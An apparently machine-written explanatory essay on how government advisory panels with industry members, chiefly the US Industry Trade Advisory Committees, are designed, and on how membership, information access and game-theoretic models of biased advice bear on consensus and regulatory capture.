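# Government advisory panels with industry members: how their design leads to consensus, division or capture, and how to build one for frontier AI developers

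## What advisory panels are, and what consensus and capture mean

An advisory panel is a group that a government sets up to give it collective advice. At least some of its members come from outside government, and it has no power to make decisions. Such panels advise on medicines, food safety, trade deals and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Many include companies that will have to obey the rules under discussion, which gives officials access to people who know the business but also gives the business a say in its own regulation. Much depends on how the government designs the panel, meaning who gets a seat, what members see and how they settle disagreements.

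The US system of Industry Trade Advisory Committees (ITACs) is a good example. The Department of Commerce runs fifteen of them jointly with the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade agreements. The International Trade Administration's *Industry Trade Advisory Center* page puts their membership at over 300 industry executives. ITAC 6 covers the digital economy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy* (2026) assigns it to advise on trade barriers, negotiations and agreements already in force.

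USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026) requires each ITAC member to present the views of a sponsoring American company or organisation. It caps each committee at 50 members and offers them no pay or travel money. Unions and non-governmental organisations may apply, though the system is centred on industry. In the term that ended in 2022, the digital committee included a director of CompTIA, a technology trade association, which announced that she would advise on behalf of its members. An old roster of the committee's predecessor, published by USTR, lists technology makers Oracle, Sun Microsystems and Intuit alongside technology buyers Procter & Gamble and the American Council of Life Insurers.

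These members have unusual access to government information. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *ITAC Operations Manual* (2018) lists what officials may share with them in confidence: American negotiating objectives, tactics, fall-back offers, and estimates of what each side could trade away. In 2018 members needed a Secret security clearance to see this information. The 2026 notice calls for a lighter background check and a signed non-disclosure agreement.

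Each affected committee must report to the President, Congress and USTR within 30 days of the President's notice that he intends to sign a trade agreement. In September 2018 the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on the Digital Economy (then numbered ITAC 8) reported on the deal that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Its report, *Trade Agreement with Mexico and potentially Canada* (2018), gave what the committee's chair called a "consensus advisory opinion". The members worked from a text posted to a secure website on 31 August, which USTR staff had repeatedly told them was not final. They welcomed its bans on restricting cross-border data flows, requiring companies to store data locally, and demanding access to source code or algorithms. They opposed the administration's proposal on government purchasing, which they saw as a step back from the access firms already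 had. They withheld judgment on Mexico's purchasing commitments because nobody had shown them the annexes.

### Why governments want such panels, and why critics distrust them

Governments lack knowledge that companies have. For instance, the digital committee noticed that the draft's definition of an "Internet Service Provider" included a phrase about not modifying content. American copyright law applies that phrase only to one narrow class of transmission service. A government lawyer could have caught this, but a company whose liability depends on the phrase is more likely to.

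They also want support for the result. USTR describes its committees as a way to hear feedback and "to build support" for its trade agenda, and the International Trade Administration credits them with letting the United States show a "united front" abroad. Congress also receives the committees' reports, so industry's endorsement helps an administration make its case at home.

They also want early warning of objections. The digital committee's record on this is mixed. In 2015 it recorded reservations about the exemptions from an encryption rule in another trade agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership. In 2018 it found that negotiators had widened the exemptions. The warning had reached the government in good time, but the negotiators either disagreed with it or had other priorities.

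Critics see the same features as privileged access. ITAC members are not bound by the conflict-of-interest laws that govern federal employees, because they are there to represent an interest. USTR may close their meetings, and the 2018 manual forbids members to share the committee's advice with anyone outside the process. The reports issued at the end of a negotiation are public, but by then the bargaining is mostly over, and consumer groups have had no chance to rebut arguments they did not hear. Companies are open about the value of a seat. When IAPMO, a plumbing industry body, placed its head of government relations on an ITAC in 2026, its chief executive welcomed the chance to bring the industry's perspective "directly into the federal trade-policy process", according to Contractor's *IAPMO Executive Dain Hansen Named to US Trade Advisory Committee*.

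### The rules that govern panels

American panels work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which has few basic requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016), Congress passed it because existing committees seemed duplicative, inefficient and short of oversight. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, wrote in a 2011 recommendation that the Act was also meant to limit the influence of special interests.

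- The agency must file a charter that states the committee's mission.
- Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and in the functions the committee performs, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce this.
- The agency must announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and accept comments.
- Anyone may ask for the documents that the committee received or wrote.
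- The charter expires after two years unless the agency renews it and shows that the committee is still worth its cost.

The Act covers any group that gives collective advice, includes at least one person from outside the federal government, and was established by a statute, the President or an agency (or is "utilized" by the President or an agency). Courts have narrowed this definition. The Act does not cover an official who consults ten executives one at a time, a group that a private contractor manages, or a group whose outside members have neither a vote nor a veto. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee are exempt from the open-meeting rule. ACUS found that confusion about these boundaries discouraged some agencies from using panels and led others to work around the Act.

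Exceptions also allow many committees to meet in private. According to government figures for part of 2011, cited by ACUS, 71% of committee meetings were fully closed, 4% were partly closed and 25% were open. These figures look worse than the reality because a large part of the system only scores grant applications, and few people would want those discussions held in public. The Congressional Research Service counted 72,200 committee members in fiscal year 2015, half of them peer reviewers for the National Institutes of Health. Under a separate exemption in the Trade Act of 1974, USTR can close a trade committee meeting when disclosure would "seriously compromise" the government's negotiating position. ITAC charters also run for four years instead of two.

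Appointing officials have considerable discretion over how to balance a panel. For the ITACs, USTR and Commerce weigh industry subsector, point of view, geography and size of firm. They also weigh an applicant's ability to contribute to the "America First Trade Policy", a criterion in tension with balancing points of view.

The ITACs are part of a larger system that Congress created in 1974. WITA's *The Private Sector and Other Stakeholders*, a summary that a Washington trade association took from the Congressional Research Service, describes three tiers. The President's Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations is at the top, and USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Nominations* (2026) announced a new four-year term for it. The second tier has five policy committees, on the environment, labour, agriculture, Africa, and state and local government. The lowest tier has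 some twenty technical committees for industry and agriculture, including the ITACs. USTR counts 26 committees and about 700 advisers in all. Because labour and environmental interests have their own committees, a union and an importer can both advise USTR for years without having to respond to each other.

The European Commission's equivalent is the expert group. The Commission or one of its departments sets it up to provide advice and expertise, and it has at least six members, who are expected to meet more than once. The Commission's 2016 rules sort members into five types: individuals acting independently; individuals representing an interest shared by several stakeholders; organisations such as companies, associations, unions and NGOs; national authorities; and other public bodies. One group can include all five. A public register lists the groups and their members. The Commission adopted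 these rules itself, whereas Congress imposed FACA on the executive by statute.

### What capture means

In the classic statement of capture, a 1971 article quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the economist George Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The reasoning is that the state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. Firms organise to win favourable rules because each stands to gain a lot, while most consumers do not organise against them because each loses too little to justify the time.

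This is valuable as a general warning, but it is too loose as a test for capture, because an industry can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else. American technology firms, for example, wanted the 2018 ban on local data storage requirements and got it. That doesn't show whether the ban was bad policy or whether the firms caused it.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter standard. To show capture, an accuser must explain what the public interest required and give evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry intended the move and acted effectively to bring it about. Explaining what the public interest required is the hardest part, since people who disagree about a rule usually disagree about that too. The requirement is still useful because it makes the accuser say what the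 policy would have been without capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. Dickinson draws on Stigler to argue against most technology-specific lawmaking, partly on the ground that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. That argument works if capture is strong, but if it is weak, the better response may be to design the process more carefully.

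Two later ideas explain how capture can happen without bribery. James Kwak, a law professor writing in the same volume, calls one of them cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook because they identify with its people, respect their standing and know them personally. Panels provide many opportunities for this, since an ITAC meets about six times a year and its members can be reappointed any number of times. But cultural capture fits poorly with the requirement of intent, because an executive can be friendly with officials without intending to influence them.

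Wendy Wagner, also a law professor, described information capture in a 2010 article on American rulemaking. An agency has to consider whatever material the parties submit, and the law gives them little reason to be brief. A well-funded industry can therefore send in so much technical detail that officials struggle to process it and thinly staffed opponents drop out. The material may all be accurate, but the industry gains influence from the volume and from being the only side that can afford to keep reading.

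Capture is a lasting shift of policy away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by that industry. This definition is close to Carpenter and Moss's and works best for judging panels. A panel is one way an industry can cause that shift. Because capture is a change in policy, an industry member's hard arguing for an employer's position is not in itself capture, and neither is biased advice that the government ignores. Measuring such a shift is a separate problem.

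### Agreement and capture are separate questions

Consensus means that no member objects to the advice, even if some are unenthusiastic. Fracture means that members resign, walk out, disown the advice or issue rival advice. Many panels end up between the two. For example, a panel that votes nine to four and publishes the minority's reasons beside the majority's has not reached consensus, but it is still working as a panel.

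Whether a panel's members agree does not show whether the panel is independent. Officials like to present unanimous advice as sound, and critics tend to treat a resignation as proof that the remaining members had something to hide, but neither inference holds. If a ministry asks a panel how much of a certain pesticide may remain on fruit, the panel may be unanimous or divided, and in either case it may be independent or captured.

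| | Policy not captured | Policy captured |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree | Growers, toxicologists and consumer groups read the same studies and all accept a stricter limit. | Pesticide makers persuade the ministry to seat only their allies, who unanimously back a limit looser than the studies support, and the ministry keeps it for years. |
| Members divide | Members split over an ambiguous study and publish two opinions, and the ministry sets a limit that the evidence supports. | Consumer members resign in protest, and the ministry adopts the unsafe limit that the makers had pressed for and leaves it in place. |

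Real cases are harder to classify. In October 2018 the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Services (2018) sent USTR its "advisory consensus" on the same North American agreement. The committee strongly objected to a cut in investor-state dispute settlement, the system that lets a foreign investor take a host government to arbitration, according to an expert cited in Style Magazine's *New trade agreement good for US digital products, says Baker Institute expert*. The agreement included the cut anyway. This defeat for a united industry panel is some evidence against capture on that point, but it is no evidence about the rest of the agreement, where the digital committee got two provisions it had ranked among its highest priorities.

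## What an official can learn from advisers who have a stake

An official who puts companies on a panel knows that they want something and can discount what they say. The companies know this and can exaggerate to compensate. Economists study this problem with models of "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. The models are very simplified, but in them economists can work out exactly how much a biased adviser can credibly say and which second adviser is worth adding.

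### One adviser with a known bias

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An official has to choose a number. The right number lies between 0 and 1, and the official considers every value equally likely. An adviser knows the right number but wants the official to choose one that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias b. Both know b. The adviser says something, and then the official chooses. In the simplest version, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the official's choice and the number that side wants, so large misses are much worse than small ones.

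Suppose the official is setting a deadline for chemical plants to report accidents, and the best deadline is somewhere between 0 and 100 days. A plant owner who wants a deadline ten days longer than the best one has a bias of 0.1.

The owner cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the official believed exact figures, an owner who knew that 50 days was best would say 60. An official who expected this would subtract 10, and the owner would then say 70. A vague statement can be credible because it makes the owner choose between two outcomes that are far apart. Suppose the owner says only "low" or "high", meaning below or above some cut c. The value of c follows in four steps.

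1. An official who hears "low" knows that the truth lies between 0 and c, and does best to choose the midpoint, c/2.
2. An official who hears "high" chooses the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + c)/2.
3. An owner who knows that the truth is exactly c wants c + b. This owner must like the two choices equally, or else owners close to the cut would switch to the other statement. So c + b must lie halfway between the two choices.
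4. The halfway point is 1/4 + c/2. Setting c + b equal to it gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is 0.3, or 30 days. "Low" leads to a deadline of 15 days and "high" leads to a deadline of 65 days. An owner who knows that 20 days is right wants 30. Since 30 is closer to 15 than to 65, the owner truthfully says "low".

Without advice the official would choose 50 days, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. With advice the error falls to 0.031, and the typical miss (the square root of the error) falls from about 29 days to about 18. At b = 0.25 the formula puts the cut at zero, so the owner would say "high" whatever the truth was, and the official would learn nothing at that or any larger value of b.

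The smaller an adviser's bias, b, the more precise the adviser's credible statements can be. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, derives the general formula for the error with N credible statements, which is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The largest possible N is the highest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Bias b | Credible statements | Expected squared error | Typical miss on a 100-day scale |
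|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 6 days |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 13 days |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 18 days |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 25 days |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 29 days |

Each range is also 4b wider than the one below it, so the owner is most precise when conceding that the deadline should be short. In the model, this precision is a reason for officials to trust admissions that go against the speaker's interest, as they already tend to do.

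How much an official can learn from a biased adviser depends on the size of the bias relative to the official's own uncertainty. Suppose the official already knows that the right deadline is between 30 and 70 days. The owner still wants ten extra days, but ten days is now a quarter of the range, so the owner has nothing credible to add. Biased advice is therefore most useful to an official who knows little, and one who already knows a lot may learn nothing from it.

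The owner loses from this as well. Before learning the truth, the owner expects to lose the official's error plus b², so both sides would prefer the most informative conversation they can sustain. Nothing guarantees that they reach it. The model always has another stable outcome in which the owner talks at random and the official ignores it. (The mathematics has held up: Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.)

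Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, covers two ways around the limit. One is a longer conversation, in which the owner first says whether the right deadline is above 20 days. If the owner says yes, the official gets to ask, with probability 5/9, whether it is above 40. The risk that there will be no second question leads owners with low figures to admit them at the start. In this example, the error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

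The other way is to let the owner decide, within a cap. If the official promises to accept any deadline up to 90 days, the owner uses everything he knows and takes his ten extra days, and the error drops to about 0.009. Limited self-regulation therefore works better than advice when the bias is small and known. But the official has to know the bias to set the cap, and has to keep the promise after seeing what the owner chose. A panel that only advises cannot work this way, because the owner has to make the decision himself.

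### Adding a second adviser

In *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), an official consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. If both want to push the official in the same direction, the official does as well by consulting only the less biased one. A second plant owner who also wants ten more days has no reason to correct the first. If the experts want to push in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. A residents' group that wants a shorter deadline will object when the owner says "high" and the truth is low. But the group has its own reasons to exaggerate, so one round does not bring out the whole truth. Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate can do so if it includes a chance for rebuttal.

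A panel of five companies with the same bias may therefore inform an official no better than one company would. The official would still miss by 18 days, even though all five had endorsed the advice. Their agreement is also weak evidence, because each would have gone along with an exaggeration by the others.

The first reason to say "may" is that the result depends on the second expert hearing the first. Suppose the official asks two owners separately and uses the shorter deadline they name. If one owner tells the truth, the other gains nothing by naming a longer deadline and hurts himself by naming a shorter one. So neither can do better than to tell the truth if the other does, even though they have the same bias. Wolitzky describes a general version, in which any disagreement leads to a choice that both advisers dislike.

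This cross-check is fragile. If advisers sometimes make honest mistakes, disagreement no longer proves that someone lied, and Wolitzky's version of full honesty breaks down when biases are large. The cross-check also fails if the owners talk beforehand, because both gain by agreeing to add ten days. An official who asks an industry panel for one agreed letter, like the American trade committees' "consensus" reports, gives up the cross-check, whatever rule the members use to reach agreement.

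The other reason is that these experts all know the same thing, whereas each real company knows about its own plants, customers and accidents. Five owners who share a bias but have different records can tell an official more than one of them could, provided that the official asks for the records.

*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* models an official who delegates the decision to an expert instead of asking for advice and then deciding. In this model, a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and the official prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. The case for opposed advisers therefore does not carry over to bodies that make the decision themselves.

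Laboratory evidence gives the theory less support. In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) had volunteers play advisers and decision makers, and varied the number of advisers and the size and direction of their biases. Decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether the two were allies or opponents. In every version, they learned more than the theory predicts. Advisers exaggerated in a simple way, and decision makers noticed and discounted it. These results support the doubt about like-minded advisers but count against the claim that an opponent fixes the problem. I would not dismiss them as an artefact of the laboratory, though real opponents on a panel have documents to produce and reputations to lose, while the volunteers were only passing messages about an abstract number.

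### Questions with more than one part

Most rules involve more than one number. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a question has several parts, an official with two or more advisers can in general learn the whole truth, however biased the advisers are.

Suppose the official must set both the reporting deadline and the amount of detail in each report. The plant owner wants a longer deadline than the official does but agrees about the detail. An insurer wants more detail but agrees about the deadline. The official should ask the owner about the detail and the insurer about the deadline. Neither can gain by lying in its answer, and the two answers together are enough to set the rule.

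The theorem requires the advisers' biases to lie along different lines, so two advisers with exactly opposite biases don't meet the condition. If the official replaced the insurer with a residents' group that only wanted a shorter deadline, the owner and the group would both be honest about detail, but both would have a reason to mislead the official about the deadline. A group that wants the exact opposite of what the industry wants can therefore be less useful than one that cares about something else.

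The result is weaker when the official's choices are limited. Suppose inspections and training share a fixed budget, and one adviser wants more spent on inspections. That adviser now has a reason to understate the need for training, because doing so would leave more money for inspections. Wolitzky reports a later theorem that rules out Battaglini's robust form of full honesty in a broad class of problems with such limits.

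*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested the idea with a two-part question (left or right, up or down). In one case the truth was "left, down" and the second adviser's favourite outcome was "right, down". Once the first adviser truthfully said "left", the second could only choose between "left, down" and "left, up", and he preferred the true one. Decision makers generally identified the truth more often with two advisers than with one. The largest improvement came when the experimenters let each adviser speak about only one part. Decision makers then followed the advice almost every time, and advisers were honest much more often.

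*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested a richer version of the game and found full honesty only in particular settings. Usually the advisers exaggerated and the decision maker learned part of the truth. Together, the two experiments are a reason to ask each adviser a narrow question rather than invite everyone to comment on everything.

### Paying advocates to find the facts

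The advisers described so far already know the truth, but often someone has to spend money to find it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an official might then prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator.

Suppose an official can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. The rule should stay as it is if there is evidence for both tightening and loosening, or for neither. The official cannot see how hard anyone searches for evidence and can only reward people according to the final decision. An investigator who earns a bonus when the rule stays the same can collect it by doing nothing. If the bonus is for a change instead, the investigator will search, but after finding evidence for one side has a reason to stop, because evidence for the other side would cancel it out and lose them the bonus.

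Using two advocates avoids this conflict. One gains if the rule tightens and the other if it loosens, so each has a reason to search for evidence. Each may hide findings that hurt their own case, but their opponent is looking for those findings. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that reward information as well as the decision, and finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents.

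Company representatives on a panel already have this incentive, because their employers pay them to search for evidence and profit if their side wins. Consumer groups and residents usually lack it. The theory requires a paid advocate on each side, so a panel that seats only the side that can pay its own advocates meets half of that requirement.

Adding advocates can lead each one to search less, even when both sides are funded. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, by Kartik, Lee and Suen, studies experts who spend resources on finding information and may then conceal it. An expert who reports nothing looks as if he is hiding something. If other experts will also report, their findings may partly clear him of that suspicion, so he has less reason to search. An official can therefore do better with one biased expert than with several, even when some of the others are biased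 in the opposite direction. How much this matters depends on whether the experts can find the same facts, because if each side can find evidence that the other cannot, leaving one side out loses that evidence.

Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, reaches a more hopeful result about a single adviser, who tells the official everything she learns. Because gathering information takes time or money, she does not gather detail that the official would not believe, so she learns less than she could have.

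Partisans can also find advocates with credentials. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2014) models two interests that recruit such advocates to represent them in the press. Recruiting is easier when experts really are divided, so the number of advocates on each side can be evidence of what experts think. But a rich enough interest can nearly always find someone, so an official who gives each side one seat will see an equal split even when experts lean heavily one way.

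### When the official does not know who wants what

The models mostly assume that the official knows every adviser's bias, but in practice a company may care much more about a rule than it admits. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, studies two experts who know only part of the truth and whose biases may be moderate or extreme. If the official worries enough about extreme biases, consulting one expert can be better than consulting both.

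In an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two advisers with hidden biases sent messages at the same time. The advisers exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down. These results give an official a practical reason to want advisers to disclose their interests, in addition to the usual ethical one.

An official can learn something from an adviser even without knowing whether the adviser is biased. Jiang describes work on stock analysts, who may or may not share investors' interests. Investors can believe an analyst's bad news but not the good news, since a biased analyst would give good news regardless. Similarly, a company's request for a stricter rule on itself is credible unless the rule would hurt its rivals more.

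Collusion is harder to deal with. Questioning advisers separately helps only if they don't share their answers, and companies in the same industry often meet through their trade associations. But lobbyists don't always want to work together. In *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination*, lobbyists discipline one another when their views are far from the policymaker's, and are more likely to join a bandwagon when their views are close to the policymaker's.

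### When only one side has the facts

An opponent is useful to the official only if it is informed. Suppose the residents' group has no idea how long an accident investigation takes. It will ask for a short deadline whatever the truth is, so the official learns nothing from its request and is back to the 18-day miss. Giving the group a seat helps only if it also gets the data and someone who can interpret them. Information capture works by exploiting an opponent's lack of data or expertise.

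An official who cannot find an informed opponent can still ask for proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap-talk models from models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose each plant keeps a reliable log of how long its last investigation took. Owners want a long deadline, so the owner with the longest investigation shows his log. The official then assumes that the silent owners had shorter investigations, so the owner with the next longest shows his log too, and so on until nearly everyone has disclosed.

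For this to work, the official must know that the logs exist and be able to check them. If some plants keep no log, an owner may be silent because they have nothing to disclose, and an owner whose investigation was short can stay silent and be mistaken for one without a log. The official therefore needs to find out what records companies hold before asking what is in them.

### When companies compete

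Rival companies can have both an opposing interest and technical knowledge, a combination that consumer groups often lack. A company whose plant already has automatic sensors may want a two-day deadline because its slower competitors could not meet it. It also knows whether their claims about the difficulty are true. Suppliers and customers can check each other in the same way, which is one reason to welcome the old trade committee's mix of companies that made technology and companies that bought it.

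On other questions, these rivals want the same thing. All plant owners gain from a cap on their liability for accidents, and all established owners gain from a licence that newcomers cannot afford. They have no reason to expose each other on those points. Even where their interests differ, they will not always expose each other, because an owner who publishes a rival's accident record can expect the rival to do the same, and both may suffer if the public loses trust in the industry.

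An official therefore has to compare the members' interests separately for each question, including when the members are AI developers. Five plant owners might give five different and useful answers about sensors but the same answer about liability, because their interests there are the same. On liability, the official needs to hear from someone who would bear the losses from an accident and has seen the plants' records.

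## Choosing which interests get seats

A government that wants advice from an industry can set up a single-interest panel, where every member comes from one side, such as employers or unions, or a mixed panel, where opposed interests serve together. The American trade system has both kinds but mostly keeps industry and labour on separate panels, and its fifty-year record provides some evidence of the effects of separating them.

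In theory, an informed opponent on the panel helps officials, but companies may be less open when one is present. There is evidence on both points from the trade committees, though most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

### How Congress divided the seats

The Trade Act of 1974 sets different membership rules for each tier. The President's committee at the top may have up to 45 members and must include labour, industry, agriculture, small business, retailers, consumers, environmental groups and state or local governments. For the policy committees below it, the Act lists several interests and ends with "other interests". The list for the technical committees, which include the ITACs, includes only industry, labour, agriculture and services. Simmons (2014), in *Other-Than-Industry Representation on Industry Trade Advisory Committees*, takes the omission of "other interests"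 as a sign that Congress meant these committees for people who work in the sector.

Congress's intent is less clear from its own reports. In 1974 the Senate's report described the technical committees as representing "the producing sectors of our economy". Five years later, when Congress amended the Act, the Senate's report said committees were expected to represent consumers and the general public as well, "as the case may be". The House's report called for inviting every major organisation to the appropriate groups, whatever its point of view.

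The statutory list for the technical committees does include labour, and unions have used this to ask for seats alongside the companies. In 2010 a trade specialist at the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, named ten of the sixteen industry committees as ones where unions could contribute.

In practice labour has its own committee of up to 30 people, all from unions. The environment committee has up to 35 seats, which are open to companies, farmers and state governments as well as environmental groups. Industry can therefore respond to environmentalists on that committee, and it also has fifteen committees of its own.

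### Who may sit on an industry committee

Under USTR's 2026 notice, an ITAC applicant must be a US citizen who is neither a full-time government employee nor a registered foreign agent. A sponsoring company must trade internationally or support others that do, and a sponsoring organisation needs a similar connection to trade. A company with majority foreign ownership cannot sponsor an applicant. If foreign owners hold 10% or more, the applicant must show that they do not control the company.

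The rules for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have loosened. In 2004 every member had to represent a business that traded internationally or an association of such businesses, unless officials made an exception. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2018 manual allowed officials to appoint NGO representatives "from time to time", provided that the NGO got at least half its revenue from American sources other than government. The 2026 notice lists unions and NGOs among the eligible organisations. But if neither an NGO nor its members trade, its appointment still depends on officials deciding that the committee needs it. The 2018 manual also barred NGO representatives from leading a committee, because it reserved the posts of chair and vice chair for full-time employees of companies and trade associations.

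The manual defined balance by sector, product line, firm size and region. These are all differences among companies, so a committee could meet all four criteria without any members from outside industry. The 2026 notice adds "points of view", which could extend balance beyond differences among companies, but it does not list which points of view count.

Balance among companies can also fail. In 2010 the Generic Pharmaceutical Association, which represents makers of cheaper copies of drugs, complained that brand-name companies had six seats on the ITACs and generic companies had one. The two groups want opposite things from a trade agreement. The 2004 agreement with Australia, for example, bars generic makers for five years from relying on a brand-name company's safety data. An official asking whether five years was too long would have heard an informed objection from the generic industry,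 but would have heard from six times as many brand-name representatives.

The 2018 manual also limited each company to one member per committee, with rare exceptions, and generally to three committees in all. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2026 charter for the digital committee sets a different test. People who want to join a second committee must clearly demonstrate that their membership would substantially advance its work. The U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's 2026 charter for the customs committee uses the same wording.

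Such limits are easy to get around because they count employers. A company that belongs to three trade associations can have its own representative on a committee, plus three association representatives who speak partly for it. To address this, the 2018 manual required association nominees to submit their associations' membership lists, which allowed officials to check for overlap. The published rosters name only the organisation that each member represents, so the public could not see the overlap.

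### Counting the corporate share

The most quoted figure comes from *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023), which found that 401 of 479 advisers, or 84%, represented business. Unions were the main group outside business, with 23. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, produced the count by listing everyone on the system's 27 committees in early 2023 and classifying them by the type of organisation they represented.

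The "business" category also includes small firms, professional associations and boards that promote farm products. Counting only large corporations and corporate trade associations gives 69%. Either way, the total depends largely on how many committees the system reserves for industry and agriculture. It shows who has access, but not whether they got what they wanted.

In the same count, 14 of the 16 advisers connected with technology represented corporate interests, and none came from a consumer, civil rights or union background, although "digital trade" rules affect privacy and competition at home. Thirty-six organisations, including Amazon, FedEx and Cargill, had two or more representatives. The group also claimed that business representatives predominated on 25 of the 26 committees below the top one. That is hard to reconcile with its own finding that corporations and their associations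 made up 40% of the environment committee, and with the fact that the committee for state and local governments had almost no members from industry as of 2014.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) replied in August. John Murphy, who directs its lobbying on trade, pointed out that only a small minority of the 14 members of the President's committee, the top committee in the system, came from business and agriculture. The critics did not dispute this, and had themselves reported that the Biden administration's new appointments gave that committee its first non-corporate majority in almost fifty years. But their claim was about nearly 500 people, of whom these 14 were a small part. Murphy gave no count for the industry committees and said only that small and large companies sat on them together.

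His argument about expertise is better. Most American trade agreements of the past thirty years have a special rule for deciding which country a brassiere comes from, because the usual test, which traces the yarn or fabric, is very difficult to apply to such a complicated garment. A negotiator needs advice from someone who makes brassieres. This is a good reason to have garment makers on a panel, but it does not explain why nobody else should be there.

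An older count, by the public health group Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health (CPATH), focused on health. In 2005, CPATH counted 42 trade advisers from the drug, tobacco, alcohol, processed food and health industries, including 20 from drug companies and seven from tobacco. It found no public health representatives on the ITACs. By 2009, it counted 65 people from those industries and two from public health organisations. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the first covered 25 committees and the second covered 31.

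Appointments can change these proportions quickly. The non-corporate majority of 2023 was not based on any new rule, and members leave when the charter expires. *Members Sought for Four Trade Advisory Committees*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reported that USTR was taking applications for new four-year terms on the President's committee and three others.

USTR's *Trade and Environment Policy Advisory Committee* lists 16 members for the 2026–2030 term. Nine come from companies or trade associations, including Amazon Web Services, Bechtel, the American Petroleum Institute and producers of steel, beef, timber and shrimp. Two come from animal welfare groups, five from policy organisations and none from unions. Business therefore holds 56% of the seats, compared with the 40% that the American Economic Liberties Project found in 2023, although the project may have classified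 some of the producers' groups differently.

Counting members by employer, even carefully, reveals little about what they want. Siegel (2026), in *Climate voices join federal trade advisory panel*, reported that two of the new policy members, George David Banks and Greg Bertelsen, are prominent conservatives who favour a fee on polluting imports. Banks said he wanted trade policy to reward American industry for its environmental performance. He may agree with the steelmakers and disagree with an importer on that question, which wouldn't show up in a count of "business" and "non-business" members.

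The industry committees' own charters took effect on 16 July 2026, and companies have begun to announce their seats. For instance, MarineLink's *Wing Group CEO Andrew Branagh Joins U.S. Department of Commerce Trade Advisory* reported that a manufacturing executive had been appointed to the small business committee. He said he looked forward to "contributing the perspective of our industry", which is the role the rules give members.

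### Whether separation produces agreement

Defenders and critics of the system both assume that if each interest has its own committee, the members of each committee will agree and the conflict will instead be between committees. There is reasonable evidence for the second part of this assumption.

In 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, a regulation that makes companies register chemicals and report on their safety. Three years later, members of the environment committee learned that some ITAC members had formally urged the U.S. government to challenge REACH at the World Trade Organization. Several environmental groups on the committee supported REACH, including the Center for International Environmental Law. Its president, Daniel Magraw, told a House subcommittee that USTR had at first resisted sharing the recommendation and that this made it hard to respond in time. He said the recommendation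 followed years of "aggressive advocacy" by the industry committee on chemicals.

That is one side's account of the delay, but Simmons confirmed the underlying problem in interviews with USTR staff. Advisers on every tier can read the draft negotiating texts but have no automatic right to see another committee's recommendations.

When companies and unions do not settle such a conflict through their committees, politicians may settle it for them, as happened with the agreement that replaced NAFTA. In September 2018 the digital and services committees each sent USTR a consensus opinion. The AFL-CIO, to which many of the unions on the labour committee belong, had opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and it withheld its support from the 2018 text because it doubted that the labour rules could be enforced. In December 2019, more than a year after the committees had reported, House Democrats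 and the administration agreed on a revision that strengthened the enforcement of labour rights and removed a ten-year protection for biologic drugs that drug companies had wanted. The AFL-CIO then endorsed the agreement.

The first half of the claim, that separation produces agreement inside each committee, is weaker. David Apol, a lawyer at USTR, told Simmons in 2013 that the committees' reports typically included both majority and minority views. Geoff Davis, a Republican congressman, said in 2009 that many ITACs were already so diverse that they struggled to agree on technically useful advice. The drug companies disagreed about who should have the seats. Labour was also divided, since the Machinists' union opposed the 2019 revision that the AFL-CIO endorsed.

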